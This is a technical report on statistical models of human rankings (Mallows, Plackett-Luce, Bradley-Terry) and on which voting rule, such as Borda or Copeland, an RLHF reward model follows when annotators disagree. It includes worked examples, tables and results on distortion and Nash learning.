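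An experiment by Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy supports this reading. They generated rankings of 200 alternatives, deleted alternatives at random, and compared the shortened rankings with rankings generated directly at the smaller size. The leading alternative's share of first places differed greatly between the two methods when φ was fixed, but was nearly identical when norm-φ was fixed, though they had no theorem to explain the match.

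Now suppose the developer keeps four good responses and adds outputs from progressively weaker models to the list. The original four haven't changed, so annotators should disagree about them exactly as often as before, and under the classic Mallows model they do.

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy generally recommend the normalized version, but add that data from the application should decide. They give a published list of the best smartphones as an example where the classic version fits, because a longer list presumably adds worse phones. If it is unclear which version fits, an experimenter can run both, as *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) did when testing rules for selecting candidates who arrive one at a time.

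### How a fixed φ misleads

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy give an example of a comparison that is easy to misread. A 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested a ranking algorithm against a baseline at φ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With 10 alternatives, the algorithm beat the baseline at the lower values. With 20, it also did so at higher values, and the paper concluded that its advantage was "even more pronounced". But the profiles with 20 alternatives contained less disagreement at every φ, so the algorithm may simply do well when disagreement is low.

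To show how this could happen, they imagine an algorithm that beats its rival only when disagreement is low. It might win below φ = 0.4 with 10 alternatives and below φ = 0.6 with 20, and so seem to gain an advantage as the number of alternatives grows. On the normalized scale, those thresholds are about 0.23 and 0.26, so the range in which it wins has barely changed. A researcher comparing two ways of training a reward model could make the same mistake by testing them on 4 and then on 50 responses at the same φ.

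The problem is worse when the population contains several groups. If two groups have unrelated central rankings, adding responses at a fixed φ concentrates each group more tightly around its central ranking and separates the two groups more clearly. A method for detecting hidden groups would then appear to benefit from longer lists because the experimenter had made the groups easier to find.

Drawing φ uniformly between 0 and 1 does not help, because the share of profiles with less than half the disagreement of random rankings rises with the number of responses, from 46% for four to 65% for ten and 90% for 50. An average over such profiles mostly reflects how a reward model behaves when annotators nearly agree, which is the least interesting case for testing aggregation. An evenly spaced grid of φ values has the same problem. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) draws norm-φ uniformly instead,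 because this spreads the profiles roughly evenly between unanimity and random rankings.

Real elections give some idea of which norm-φ values are plausible. *Map of Elections* (2024) reports that, with 10 candidates, a norm-φ of 0.75 best matched a set of political elections and 0.73 best matched a set of surveys. A norm-φ of 0.75 corresponds to a φ of about 0.70 with four responses, 0.83 with ten and 0.96 with 50. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues compared artificial profiles with a large collection of real ones of many sizes, and found that Mallows profiles with norm-φ between 0.2 and 0.7 were among those that resembled the real profiles. None of these values comes from people comparing chatbot responses, so they are starting points at best.

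A φ estimated from short rankings can also be wrong for long ones. For example, a φ of 0.6, estimated from rankings of 50 to 60 songs, would give 160-song profiles a norm-φ of about 0.04, well under half the level in the real data.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* reports a φ of 0.219 for an AI judge's rankings of five models. The top model beat the runner-up only 57.6% of the time, which suggests that the paper uses the exponential notation and that its φ corresponds to about 0.80 in this report's notation. For five models, 0.80 is a norm-φ of 0.82, which is close to random. Using 0.80 to simulate rankings of 50 models would give a norm-φ of 0.28, and the simulated rankings would agree with each other far more than the judge's did.

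## How does the Plackett-Luce model differ, and does it favour the reward model under test?

The Plackett-Luce model gives each response its own positive weight, instead of using a central ranking and φ. An annotator builds a ranking from the top, choosing one response at a time, and responses with larger weights are more likely to be chosen next. Luce introduced the model in 1959, and Plackett did so independently in 1975. Its probabilities for pairs of responses are exactly those that a standard reward model assumes, which makes it a much easier test than the Mallows model.

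### Choosing from the top

If response i has weight w(i), the probability of the ranking i₁, i₂, …, iₘ is

P = w(i₁)/(w(i₁) + w(i₂) + … + w(iₘ)) × w(i₂)/(w(i₂) + … + w(iₘ)) × … × w(iₘ)/w(iₘ).

Each factor is one choice: the weight of the chosen response, divided by the total weight of those still available.

Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. To sample a ranking by hand, we divide the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to the weights, so A covers 0 to 0.571, B covers 0.571 to 0.857 and C covers the rest. A random number of 0.62 puts B first. A and C remain, with weights 4 and 1, so A now covers 0 to 0.8. A second random number of 0.85 puts C second, so A comes last. The ranking B, C, A has probability 2/7 × 1/5, or 0.057.

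With these weights, the model comes very close to a Mallows model with φ = 0.5:

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce, weights 4, 2, 1 | Mallows, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The two models differ only when B comes first. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* lists among the Mallows model's properties that a response's chance of first place falls by the same factor with each step down the central ranking. Here that gives A, B and C odds of 4 to 2 to 1, the same as the Plackett-Luce weights. After ranking B first, the Plackett-Luce annotator still prefers A to C by 4 to 1. The Mallows annotator prefers A to C by only 2 to 1, because the two are neighbours once B is removed. Plackett-Luce weights represent how much better one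 response is than another, while the Mallows model uses only their order.

### Adding noise and sorting

*Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) recommends a second, faster way to sample from the model. The method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each response, adds −log(−log u) to the logarithm of the response's weight, and sorts the responses by their totals. The added term follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

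| Response | Log-weight | u | Gumbel noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.386 | 0.20 | −0.476 | 0.910 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.75 | 1.246 | 1.939 |
| C | 0 | 0.70 | 1.031 | 1.031 |

The result is again B, C, A. *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) credits Yellott with proving in 1977 that this procedure gives a Plackett-Luce model if and only if the noise terms are independent Gumbel variables with the same scale.

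The noise can represent differences between annotators rather than mistakes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe a population in which every response has a fixed true score and each annotator adds a personal bias to it. Each annotator then answers consistently, and the randomness comes from which annotator does the comparison.

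However, an annotator's biases toward different responses are independent. An annotator who is unusually fond of one blunt answer is no more likely than anyone else to like another blunt answer. A single Plackett-Luce model can therefore represent individual differences in taste, but not camps of annotators who share the same tastes. Representing camps requires a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, which *MoPLEx* (2026) fits to rankings of language-model responses.

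### Setting the amount of disagreement

Multiplying every weight by 10 doesn't change the ranking probabilities, because only the ratios between weights matter. Thies and colleagues note that researchers therefore usually make the weights add up to 1. But multiplying every log-weight by a constant c changes how much annotators agree, as the dispersion parameter does in the Mallows model. At c = 0, all rankings are equally likely. At c = 2, the weights 4, 2 and 1 become 16, 4 and 1, and A's share of first places rises from 57% to 76%. As c grows further, annotators converge on the same ranking.

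To compare the two models fairly, an experimenter could match them on normalized swap distance. The expected number of swaps is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that the lighter response comes first. For weights 4, 2 and 1 this is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/5, or 0.87, against 1.5 for random rankings, a normalized distance of 0.58. A binary search over c would find the value that gives any chosen norm-φ. (This matching step is a proposal, not established practice.)

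The weights can also be unevenly spaced. Weights of 10, 9 and 1 describe two good responses that annotators can hardly tell apart and one that they mostly reject. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) describes this as an advantage over Condorcet's model, which uses the same probability for every pair and so can't represent how strong a preference is. But the paper also calls Plackett-Luce "quite restricted", because it describes each alternative with a single number and its noise always has the same shape.

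### Why its pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model

In the noise-and-sort method, the order of A and C depends only on their own two totals. B has no influence, so removing it leaves a Plackett-Luce model with the same weights for A and C. For two responses, the product formula reduces to

P(A over C) = w(A)/(w(A) + w(C)) = σ(r(A) − r(C)), where r = log w.

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the log-weights as scores.

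By the same reasoning, the odds of choosing A over C are the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Mallows model lacks this property. At φ = 0.5, A is four times as likely as C to be the favourite when B is available, but only 3.2 times as likely when A and C are the only options.

People's choices between texts also lack independence of irrelevant alternatives, as *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues with an example. If half of a population likes dogs and half likes cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half of the choices. Adding the answer "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" with half. A model with independence of irrelevant alternatives instead gives each answer a third.

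This can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer concise ones, and each chooses a favourite from three similar detailed answers and one concise one. Each detailed answer gets about 23% of the choices and the concise one gets 30%, so the concise answer scores highest. Xu and colleagues report the same reversal with real text. When each query had three GPT-4 responses and one from GPT-3.5, the reward model scored the GPT-3.5 responses higher, although a large majority preferred GPT-4's. Training on pairs gave the correct result, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in ordinary pairwise training.

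### A test on the reward model's own assumption

Data from a single Plackett-Luce model satisfy the assumption that a Bradley-Terry reward model makes. With enough comparisons linking all the responses, the best-fitting scores therefore approach the true log-weights, up to a constant, whichever pairs the experimenter selects. In every pair, a majority also prefers the response with the higher weight, so in a large sample Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all return the same order, and the test can't show which of these rules the reward model follows.

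Plackett-Luce data still make a good control. If a reward model fails to recover the weights, the problem is the amount of data, the network or the training code, not how the model handles conflicting preferences.

*ResponseRank* is a precedent for adding a second generator. Its simulated annotators followed a Bradley-Terry model in one dataset and a drift-diffusion model in another. The drift-diffusion model is a standard account of decision-making in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The researchers tuned both models to an error rate of about 8%, so that the datasets differed mainly in how the choices and response times were generated.

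A different noise distribution may not make the test much harder, however. Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise gives Thurstone's model. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.667 each. A then beats C with probability 0.806 under Thurstone's model and 0.800 under Bradley-Terry. Under Mallows the probability is 0.762, which is much further from the Bradley-Terry figure.

### Where Mallows data break the assumption

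In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1. The Mallows probabilities rise more slowly with distance:

| Places apart | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Bradley-Terry, extrapolated from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.934 | 0.970 |

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce a set of pairwise probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For the Mallows model at φ = 0.5, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.693 + 0.693 − 1.163 = 0.223.

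Training instead finds a compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training minimizes the average divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted model gives probabilities of 0.651 for neighbours and 0.777 for the outer pair, which are both slightly wrong but preserve the correct order.

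More data will not remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues constructed one set of preferences that satisfied the Bradley-Terry assumption and another that violated it but had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting scores for both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the set that satisfied the assumption but was still 6.6 for the set that violated it.

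### How the best response can come second

Because the compromise depends on which pairs annotators compare, an unlucky selection can put the responses in the wrong order. Take a Mallows model with φ = 0.8 and six responses, numbered from best to worst. The annotators compare only five pairs: 1–6, 6–5, 5–4, 4–3 and 3–2. (This example is an original calculation.)

1. Response 1 beats response 6, five places below it, with probability 0.695. The log-odds are 0.822.
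2. In each of the other four pairs, the better response wins with probability 0.556. The log-odds are 0.223.
3. The five pairs form a chain with no loop, so the reward model can fit all of them exactly. Response 1 scores 0.822 above response 6.
4. Response 2 is four steps above response 6, so it scores 4 × 0.223 = 0.893 above it.
5. Response 1 therefore scores 0.07 below response 2.

The best response comes second even with unlimited data. The model predicts that 48% of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, while the true figure is 56%.

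Step 3 follows from *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, in which Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove that when an item is compared with only one other item, and each has won at least once, the fitted gap between them exactly matches the observed frequencies. Responses 1 and 2 are at the ends of the chain, so each is compared with only one other response. Removing an end leaves a shorter chain to which the same result applies.

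Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that if one item beats another head to head, and has more wins and fewer losses than the other against every remaining item, the fitted scores never rank it lower. That guarantee doesn't apply here because responses 1 and 2 are never compared with each other and have no opponents in common. If they were compared as often as the other pairs, response 1 would come out ahead by about 0.18.

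The reversal occurs only when the chain is long enough and there is enough disagreement. With five responses and the same φ, the best response stays ahead by only 0.002. With six, the order is also wrong at φ = 0.5 but correct at φ = 0.2. Plackett-Luce data would give the right order in every case, so a test using only such data would not reveal the problem.

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. OpenAI used every pair from each InstructGPT ranking, which rules out such a chain within a prompt. But Sun and colleagues describe typical reward-model data as very sparse, with each response appearing in only one comparison. The network then has to connect responses through similarities in their text, and nobody can easily check whether these connections behave like the chain.

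Comparisons can also produce a misleading ranking when the data are complete. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks robot-style control policies by comparing their rewards on individual trials. One policy earns 1 on 70% of trials and 0 on the rest, while another averages 0.85. The first wins about 70% of their comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it higher despite its lower average of 0.7. This order agrees with the majority of comparisons, but the comparisons don't record the size of each win.

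### Ranking losses and MallowsPO

Both models have also become training objectives. A developer can train the reward model to maximize the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs. Each response's weight is e^r, where r is its reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this loss and shows that it equals the usual Bradley-Terry loss when there are only two responses.

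A similar substitution works for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by the change in its log-probability during training, multiplied by a constant. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses the Plackett-Luce form of DPO to train on ordered lists of video captions. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adds protection against errors in the observed rankings.

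MallowsPO, by Chen and colleagues, builds each prompt's estimated dispersion into the DPO loss. In the version based on Spearman's distance, the loss for a comparison becomes

−log σ(−2 log φ(x) × (score of chosen − score of rejected)),

where φ(x) is the dispersion for prompt x. The multiplier is 1.39 at φ = 0.5 and 0.21 at φ = 0.9, so prompts on which people disagree have less influence. A value of about 0.61 gives ordinary DPO. A second version replaces the logistic function with the pairwise formula of the swap-distance model.

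The results modestly favour MallowsPO. With GPT-4 as judge, a small language model trained with it beat one trained with DPO in 51% to 58% of comparisons on familiar kinds of prompts and 53% to 61% on unfamiliar ones. Adding the dispersion term to three existing methods for a larger model raised their length-controlled win rates by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. These rates adjust for the judge's bias toward long answers. Chen and colleagues leave open why the method works. Like any single Mallows model, it also can't represent a population split into two camps.

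*Beyond Pairwise* extended the idea to annotators who pick their top few responses from a longer list. It compared a Plackett-Luce objective with one from a Mallows variant that uses a different distance. In that variant, the better of two responses wins with probability 1/(1 + φ) no matter how far apart they are. The following results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo:

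| Training method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows variant, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% |

Keeping the rankings whole worked much better than splitting them into pairs, but the advantage over ordinary DPO almost disappears after the length adjustment. An existing reward model supplied all the rankings, so these results show which objective trains a language model well, not which one describes disagreement between people.

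### Polarized opinion and proportional hazards

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, identifies another restriction by relating the Plackett-Luce model to Cox's proportional hazards model, which describes how long patients survive. A patient's hazard at a given time is the death rate at that time among similar patients who have survived until then. Cox's model assumes that the ratio of two patients' hazards stays constant over time. The formula used to fit Cox's model has the same form as the Plackett-Luce probability.

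In Nagpal's analogy, the value an annotator gets from a response replaces survival time. Proportional hazards then imply that if one response has a larger share of ratings above some level, it has at least as large a share above every other level. Polarizing responses violate this. Suppose half the annotators give a response 5 out of 5 and half give it 1, while everyone gives a bland response 3. The bland response has more ratings above 2 but fewer above 4. Nagpal concludes that Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models will probably misestimate preferences on polarizing topics, and suggests collecting absolute ratings as well.

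The paper argues from the formulas and reports no experiments. The argument also has little force for a single pair of responses, since a score gap can match any split short of unanimity. With three responses, the problem is easy to see in the earlier profile of five annotators, where three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Fitting a Plackett-Luce model to the complete rankings gives B a lead of 0.49 over A, wider than the 0.31 from separate pairs. (These are original calculations.)

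| Position of A | Actual share of annotators | Fitted Plackett-Luce model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 32% |
| Second | 0% | 42% |
| Third | 40% | 26% |

The fitted model treats A as a middling response, and makes second place its most likely position even though no annotator put it there.

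## Which voting rule does a reward model follow when annotators conflict?

A short calculus proof shows that, under idealized conditions, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda counts. Real training does not meet those conditions, so the ranking can differ from the Borda order in several ways.

### Deriving the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for RLHF. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

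Let P(i, j) be the share of annotators who prefer response i to response j. The average Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

−P(i, j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(j, i) log σ(r(j) − r(i)).

Its derivative with respect to r(i) is σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(i, j), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. The rest follows in four steps:

1. If every pair appears equally often, the derivative of the total loss with respect to r(i) is the sum of these differences over all opponents j.
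2. At the minimum this sum is zero, so Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ P(i, j). Divided by the number of opponents, the right-hand side is the Borda count of i.
3. Add one half to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes f(r(i)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(j)) over all responses. This is the same function for every i.
4. Since f always rises with t, a response with a higher score must have a higher Borda count, and vice versa.

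The earlier profile of five annotators (three with the ranking A, B, C and two with B, C, A) shows what the fitted scores get right:

| Response | Predicted wins | Actual wins | Average of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% against B, 78% against C | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 58% against A, 82% against C | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 22% against A, 18% against B | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

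Every individual prediction is wrong, but every average is right.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that annotators compare uniformly random pairs, that the data are unlimited, and that training can give each response any score. They add a small penalty on large scores, because a response that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. The penalty adds another increasing term to f, so it doesn't affect the order of the responses.

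If every annotator compares every pair, the result holds exactly for the sample's Borda counts, even with five annotators. The second condition, unlimited data, is needed only to make those counts match the population's. An experiment with complete synthetic rankings and unconstrained scores therefore has a known outcome and is mainly a check of the training code. There is more to learn from testing the other two conditions.

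### When some comparisons are more common

The responses that annotators compare usually come from a language model, which produces some kinds of answer more often than others. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for this case too, as long as the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The reward model then ranks responses by a weighted Borda count, which is the chance that a response beats an opponent drawn at random from that distribution.

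The weights can decide the winner. In the five-annotator profile, A does better than B against each other, but B does much better than A against C. Working through the weighted counts, B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and A comes first if C makes up less. In the original example, C declined to give career advice. Whether the reward model favours a direct recommendation or a balanced answer would therefore depend on how often the language model declines. (This threshold is an original calculation.)

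Adding reworded versions of a response has the same effect. If the list contains four versions of A, one B and one C, and annotators are indifferent between the versions of A, C's share falls to one-sixth and A takes the lead. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. With suitable weights, adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the scores. However, someone must first choose how to measure the similarity between two responses.

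If the pairs are not independent draws, the order need not follow any Borda count. Each response's predicted wins still add up to its actual wins, but responses face different opponents, so step 3 no longer gives one function for all of them. In the previous section's chain of six responses, for example, response 2 won a smaller share of its comparisons than response 1 but got a higher score because it faced a stronger opponent.

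### When responses share parameters

A reward model that can set each response's score independently never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers i to j, then anyone who ranks j above a third response ranks i above it too, so i has the higher Borda count. Social choice theorists call this property Pareto optimality. But a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it can't adjust one without affecting others.

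Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that training the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a wide family of convex losses, can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The second axiom requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a weighted sum can produce it.

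A small example shows how both failures happen. Three annotators rank four responses with two features each. Two of the annotators prefer whichever response has the larger total, so they rank A, B, D, C. The third wants as little as possible of the first feature, and ranks D, C, B, A. Training on all the pairs gives these scores:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
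| A | 2 | 10 | 0.81 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, yet C scores higher. The model predicts that 49.7% of annotators prefer D. The majority's ranking is A, B, D, C, which equal weights on the two features would produce, so the model also violates pairwise majority consistency. (The example is original, but it follows the construction in the published proofs.)

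The fit without D shows why. A majority of two to one prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so the best score for B is halfway between the scores of A and C. Because A and B have the same second feature, the model can give B that score only if it gives the second feature no weight. But two of the annotators prefer D to C only because of that feature. When D is added, the disputed comparisons between responses whose features are far apart still mostly determine the weights. D changes them only slightly, because C and D have almost the same features and the loss is nearly the same whichever of them scores higher.

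The proof by Ge and colleagues does the same with close copies of all three original responses. In the printed version, one group's stated weights mistakenly rank the copy of C below C. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that this small mistake is correctable. Putting more weight on the second feature fixes it, and the theorem stands.

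A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that both failures persist when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. In the polynomial proof, the number of responses grows with the degree, so no fixed degree is always enough, but extra flexibility may still help on a given dataset.

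Hollender and Kraiczy also find that the choice of comparisons can make a linear reward model satisfy Pareto optimality. Under some further assumptions, this happens when the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and point evenly in all directions. The model can still violate pairwise majority consistency.

Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, which limits the practical importance of the Pareto result. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

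### A rule that satisfies both axioms

Ge and colleagues first try a simple repair: penalizing the model only for disagreeing with the majority on each pair. This achieves pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They prove that no rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality if its output must come from a weighted sum. Sometimes no weighted sum can produce the majority ranking. Whatever ranking the rule returns instead, there is a set of annotator rankings with the same majorities for which that output reverses a unanimous preference.

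The proposed rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, allows only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that such a ranking can put first, it chooses the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. It then fills each later place in the same way. Each step requires solving small linear programs. The rule satisfies both axioms, and a response that a majority ranks first always wins. The proof assumes that a weighted sum can also produce each annotator's own ranking.

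Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and measure how far a linear model is from satisfying the axioms. They add a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. New responses have no correction, so a second version of the method also penalizes mistakes that the weighted sum makes on its own. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, it produced about 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

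Better features can also reveal conflicts that no set of scores can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and the second from preferences that no set of scores can match. In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. A model with only one of two features cannot distinguish two of the responses. Adding the other feature lets it distinguish all three, but no scores fit a cycle. Calculating the losses shows that the lowest achievable total is the same in both cases, so the added feature only moves loss from the first part to the second.

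In the experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Limited data or imperfect training probably explains this. With unlimited data, extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a model could ignore them.

### Does one label per pair restore majority rule?

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) address why RLHF works so well even though reward models can overrule majorities. They argue that the problem disappears under realistic labeling, where each pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one labeler. Different labelers may compare different pairs, and their answers may form cycles. They prove that if training can also give each response any score, the reward model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

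The Borda theorem explains why. With one label per pair, every observed share is either 0% or 100%, so a response's Borda count is the share of its contests that it wins, which is also its Copeland score. But the "majority" in this theorem is a majority of the collected labels, which here means one annotator's label for each pair.

The five-annotator profile shows how much this matters. Suppose a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. B always beats C, which leaves three possibilities:

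| Labels | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A beats both B and C | 36% | A |
| B beats A | 40% | B |
| A beats B, but C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |

A is the Condorcet winner in the population but comes first only 36% of the time. If one annotator labels all three pairs instead, the reward model reproduces that annotator's ranking, so A comes first 60% of the time. These figures are original calculations. The theorem therefore shows that the model's ranking is consistent with its labels, but not that it matches what most people want.

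Among real datasets, InstructGPT's largely meets the condition, because one labeler ranked all the responses to a prompt and OpenAI used every pair. MultiPref doesn't meet it, because it has four labels per comparison. When a prompt has only two responses and one label, the condition holds but the theorem adds little, because the chosen response wins automatically.

A large network doesn't learn a separate score for every response, and thousands of users may ask nearly the same question. If the network treats their prompts as alike, single labels from different people act like repeated labels on one pair. The observed shares then return to values such as 60%, and the Borda result applies again. Nobody seems to have directly tested this inference from the theorem.

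Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" because it comes from the cost of hiring more labelers. When several labels are available, they recommend training on the majority's choice, which makes the reward model follow the Copeland rule. However, even four labels can fail to identify the majority.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Another way to judge a method is by how satisfied people are with the result. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response. Each person chooses between responses x and y by their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring x with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter η sets how reliably choices follow utilities.

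A method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 3 means people could get as little as a third of the best possible average.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people give response A a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 80% give A a utility of 0 and everything else 0.1. At η = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority's strong preference counts for little more than a mild one. The data look as if everyone were indifferent, but A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08. (The numbers are original, but the construction is theirs.)

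Gölz and colleagues use such populations to prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

for every number of responses. For large η this is about η/2. When nothing limits how far training can move the language model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most the square of this expression, and for large η it is at least about η, or twice the unavoidable amount.

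| η | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, RLHF keeps the language model close to its starting point, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In the proof, nearly all comparisons of responses a and b are with a third response, c, so the scores of a and b mostly reflect how often they beat c. If the starting model almost never produces c, the choice is between a and b, and training can favor the one with far lower average utility.

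This example requires the compared responses to be very different from those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad RLHF can get when both sets of responses come from the same distribution. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even at a fixed η.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the unavoidable minimum, whether or not the trained model must stay near the starting model. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, rather than to score each response individually. They then train a language model to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent, often by having it compete against versions of itself.

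For a single prompt with no limit on training, the result is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has probability 1, as A does in the five-annotator profile. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two, so equal margins give each a third.

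The distortion results are a good argument for Nash learning, but they describe worst cases and don't show that it gives higher average utility on a typical population. They also depend on the assumption that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues add that near-duplicates can affect a maximal lottery, although exact duplicates don't.

Good average results can also hide poor results for some groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the method to possibly overlapping groups that the developer specifies in advance, such as users with certain settings. With enough data, its algorithm achieves the same optimal bound for every group at once, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

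Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The algorithm lowers distortion by giving different people different responses, which a reward model with one score per response can't do.

### Majority, compromise or average utility?

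None of these results settles which rule a reward model should follow. Ge and colleagues argue that when people disagree because of their values, developers should judge methods by axioms rather than by how well they estimate a shared truth. They consider two axioms central, one of which is pairwise majority consistency. Xiao and colleagues also think a good rule should respect majorities in at least one of several senses, and Borda satisfies none of them.

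The five-annotator profile is a good argument for their side. B leads under Borda only because C is on the list, even though nobody ranks C first. Annotators can also gain by lying under Borda, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If two of the three people who favour A pretended to rank B last, A would win six comparisons to B's five.

The case for Borda is that it rewards broad acceptance, which B has and A lacks. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across the annotators' rankings, so each person's opinion counts on the same scale. Halpern and colleagues note the usual objection that Borda can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

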